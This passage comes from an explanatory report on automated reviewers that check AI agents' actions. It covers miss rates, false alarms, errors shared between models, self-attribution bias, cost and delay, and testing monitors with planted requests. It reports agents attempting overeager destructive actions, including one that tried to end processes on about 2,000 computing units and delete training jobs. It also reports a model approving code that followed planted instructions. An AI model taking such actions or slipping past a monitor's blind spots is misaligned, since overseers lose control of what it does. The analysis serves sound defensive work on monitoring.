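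| Checked actions | Dangerous ones | Dangerous ones let through | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 17 | About 4,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 170 | About 40,000 |

A person who checked a random 2% of the million actions and never made a mistake would let 98 dangerous ones through. Automated review is therefore a large improvement on human sampling. But if the volume grew tenfold, the miss rate would have to fall to 1.7% to keep the number of dangerous actions that get through at 17.

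The quick filter alone would let through about 7 dangerous actions in a million, compared with 17 when the reasoned check is added, but it would block 85,000 harmless ones. The reasoned check avoids about 7,800 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it allows. Those 7,800 false alarms would cost about $1,300 if each led the agent to make one more request, at OpenClaw's 17 cents, or about $23,000 if each took a person 90 seconds. A deployer might prefer the quick filter alone if a dangerous action would do more damage than that.

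Automated review may also raise the number of actions agents take. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If their agents also take 25% more actions and the miss rate stays the same, 25% more dangerous actions get through.

### Shared blind spots

A deployer could add a second reviewer. If each reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes were independent, about 3 of 100 dangerous actions would get past both. If their mistakes overlapped, so that the second reviewer missed 60% of what the first had missed, about 10 would.

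*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Adding a second reviewer could therefore help less as models improve, even if each reviewer gets better.

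Models also judge their own actions more leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed planted instructions. Auto mode and Auto-review avoid this problem by judging actions outside the agent's conversation, but they can still share weaknesses with the agent because of their training.

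Even so, a reviewer from the same developer as the agent can catch many overeager actions. In Anthropic's test, a Claude model blocked about 43 of the 52 that Claude agents attempted. Anthropic also describes an agent inside the company that tried to end processes across about 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs using hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. These results weaken Catalini and colleagues' objection to AI checkers, though nobody has shown how many of the misses come from shared blind spots.

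Extra reviewers also add false alarms. Jing and colleagues tested pairs of reviewers on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software. In one pair, the second reviewer blocked the only request the first had wrongly approved, but also refused 171 legitimate requests.

### The cost of a check

Automated checks cost very little. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Caper's reviewer cost $0.019 per task, and a typical check took 3.2 seconds. Even if each check cost $0.019, a million would cost $19,000, compared with $3 million for human checks at $3 each.

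The delay from review could matter more than the price. For an agent that makes a request every 34 seconds, a 3.2-second check adds about 9% to the time. If the agent became ten times faster and the reviewer didn't, the check would nearly double the time per request, so the reviewer has to get faster along with the agent.

A deployer who switches to a smaller, faster reviewer may get much worse judgements. On the access-control requests, the larger of two Qwen models was right 99.1% of the time, while the smaller was right 69.4% of the time and approved 261 of 448 forbidden requests. Lower prices for automated review therefore help only if they apply to reviewers that are good enough.

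### Who reviews the reviewer

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) describes the overall reliability of model-based monitors as "poorly understood". Reading a random sample of approved actions would do little to change that, because in the example with a million actions, only one approved action in about 58,600 is dangerous. At 1.5 minutes per action, a person would need an average of nearly 1,500 hours to find one.

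A deployer can learn much more by planting test requests, as with human reviewers. If the true miss rate is 17%, an estimate from 200 planted requests would usually be within about five percentage points of it. The planted requests have to resemble the agent's real work, because a deployer who tests only with obvious data leaks would learn little about how the reviewer handles "cancel my old jobs".

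The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of a reviewer's quality. In one set of tests by Jing and colleagues, a reviewer gave no usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases because its output was in the wrong format. The software blocked all of those actions, so counting blocks would have made a faulty reviewer look strict.

The researchers also found that changing how a reviewer gives its answers can cause it to refuse legitimate requests it used to approve, even when it approves more requests overall. Deployers should therefore rerun the same cases after every change and compare the results case by case. People still have to choose the cases, decide what miss rate is acceptable and respond to alerts. The amount of work in the first two tasks depends more on how many kinds of action an agent can take and how often the reviewer changes than on how many actions the agent takes.
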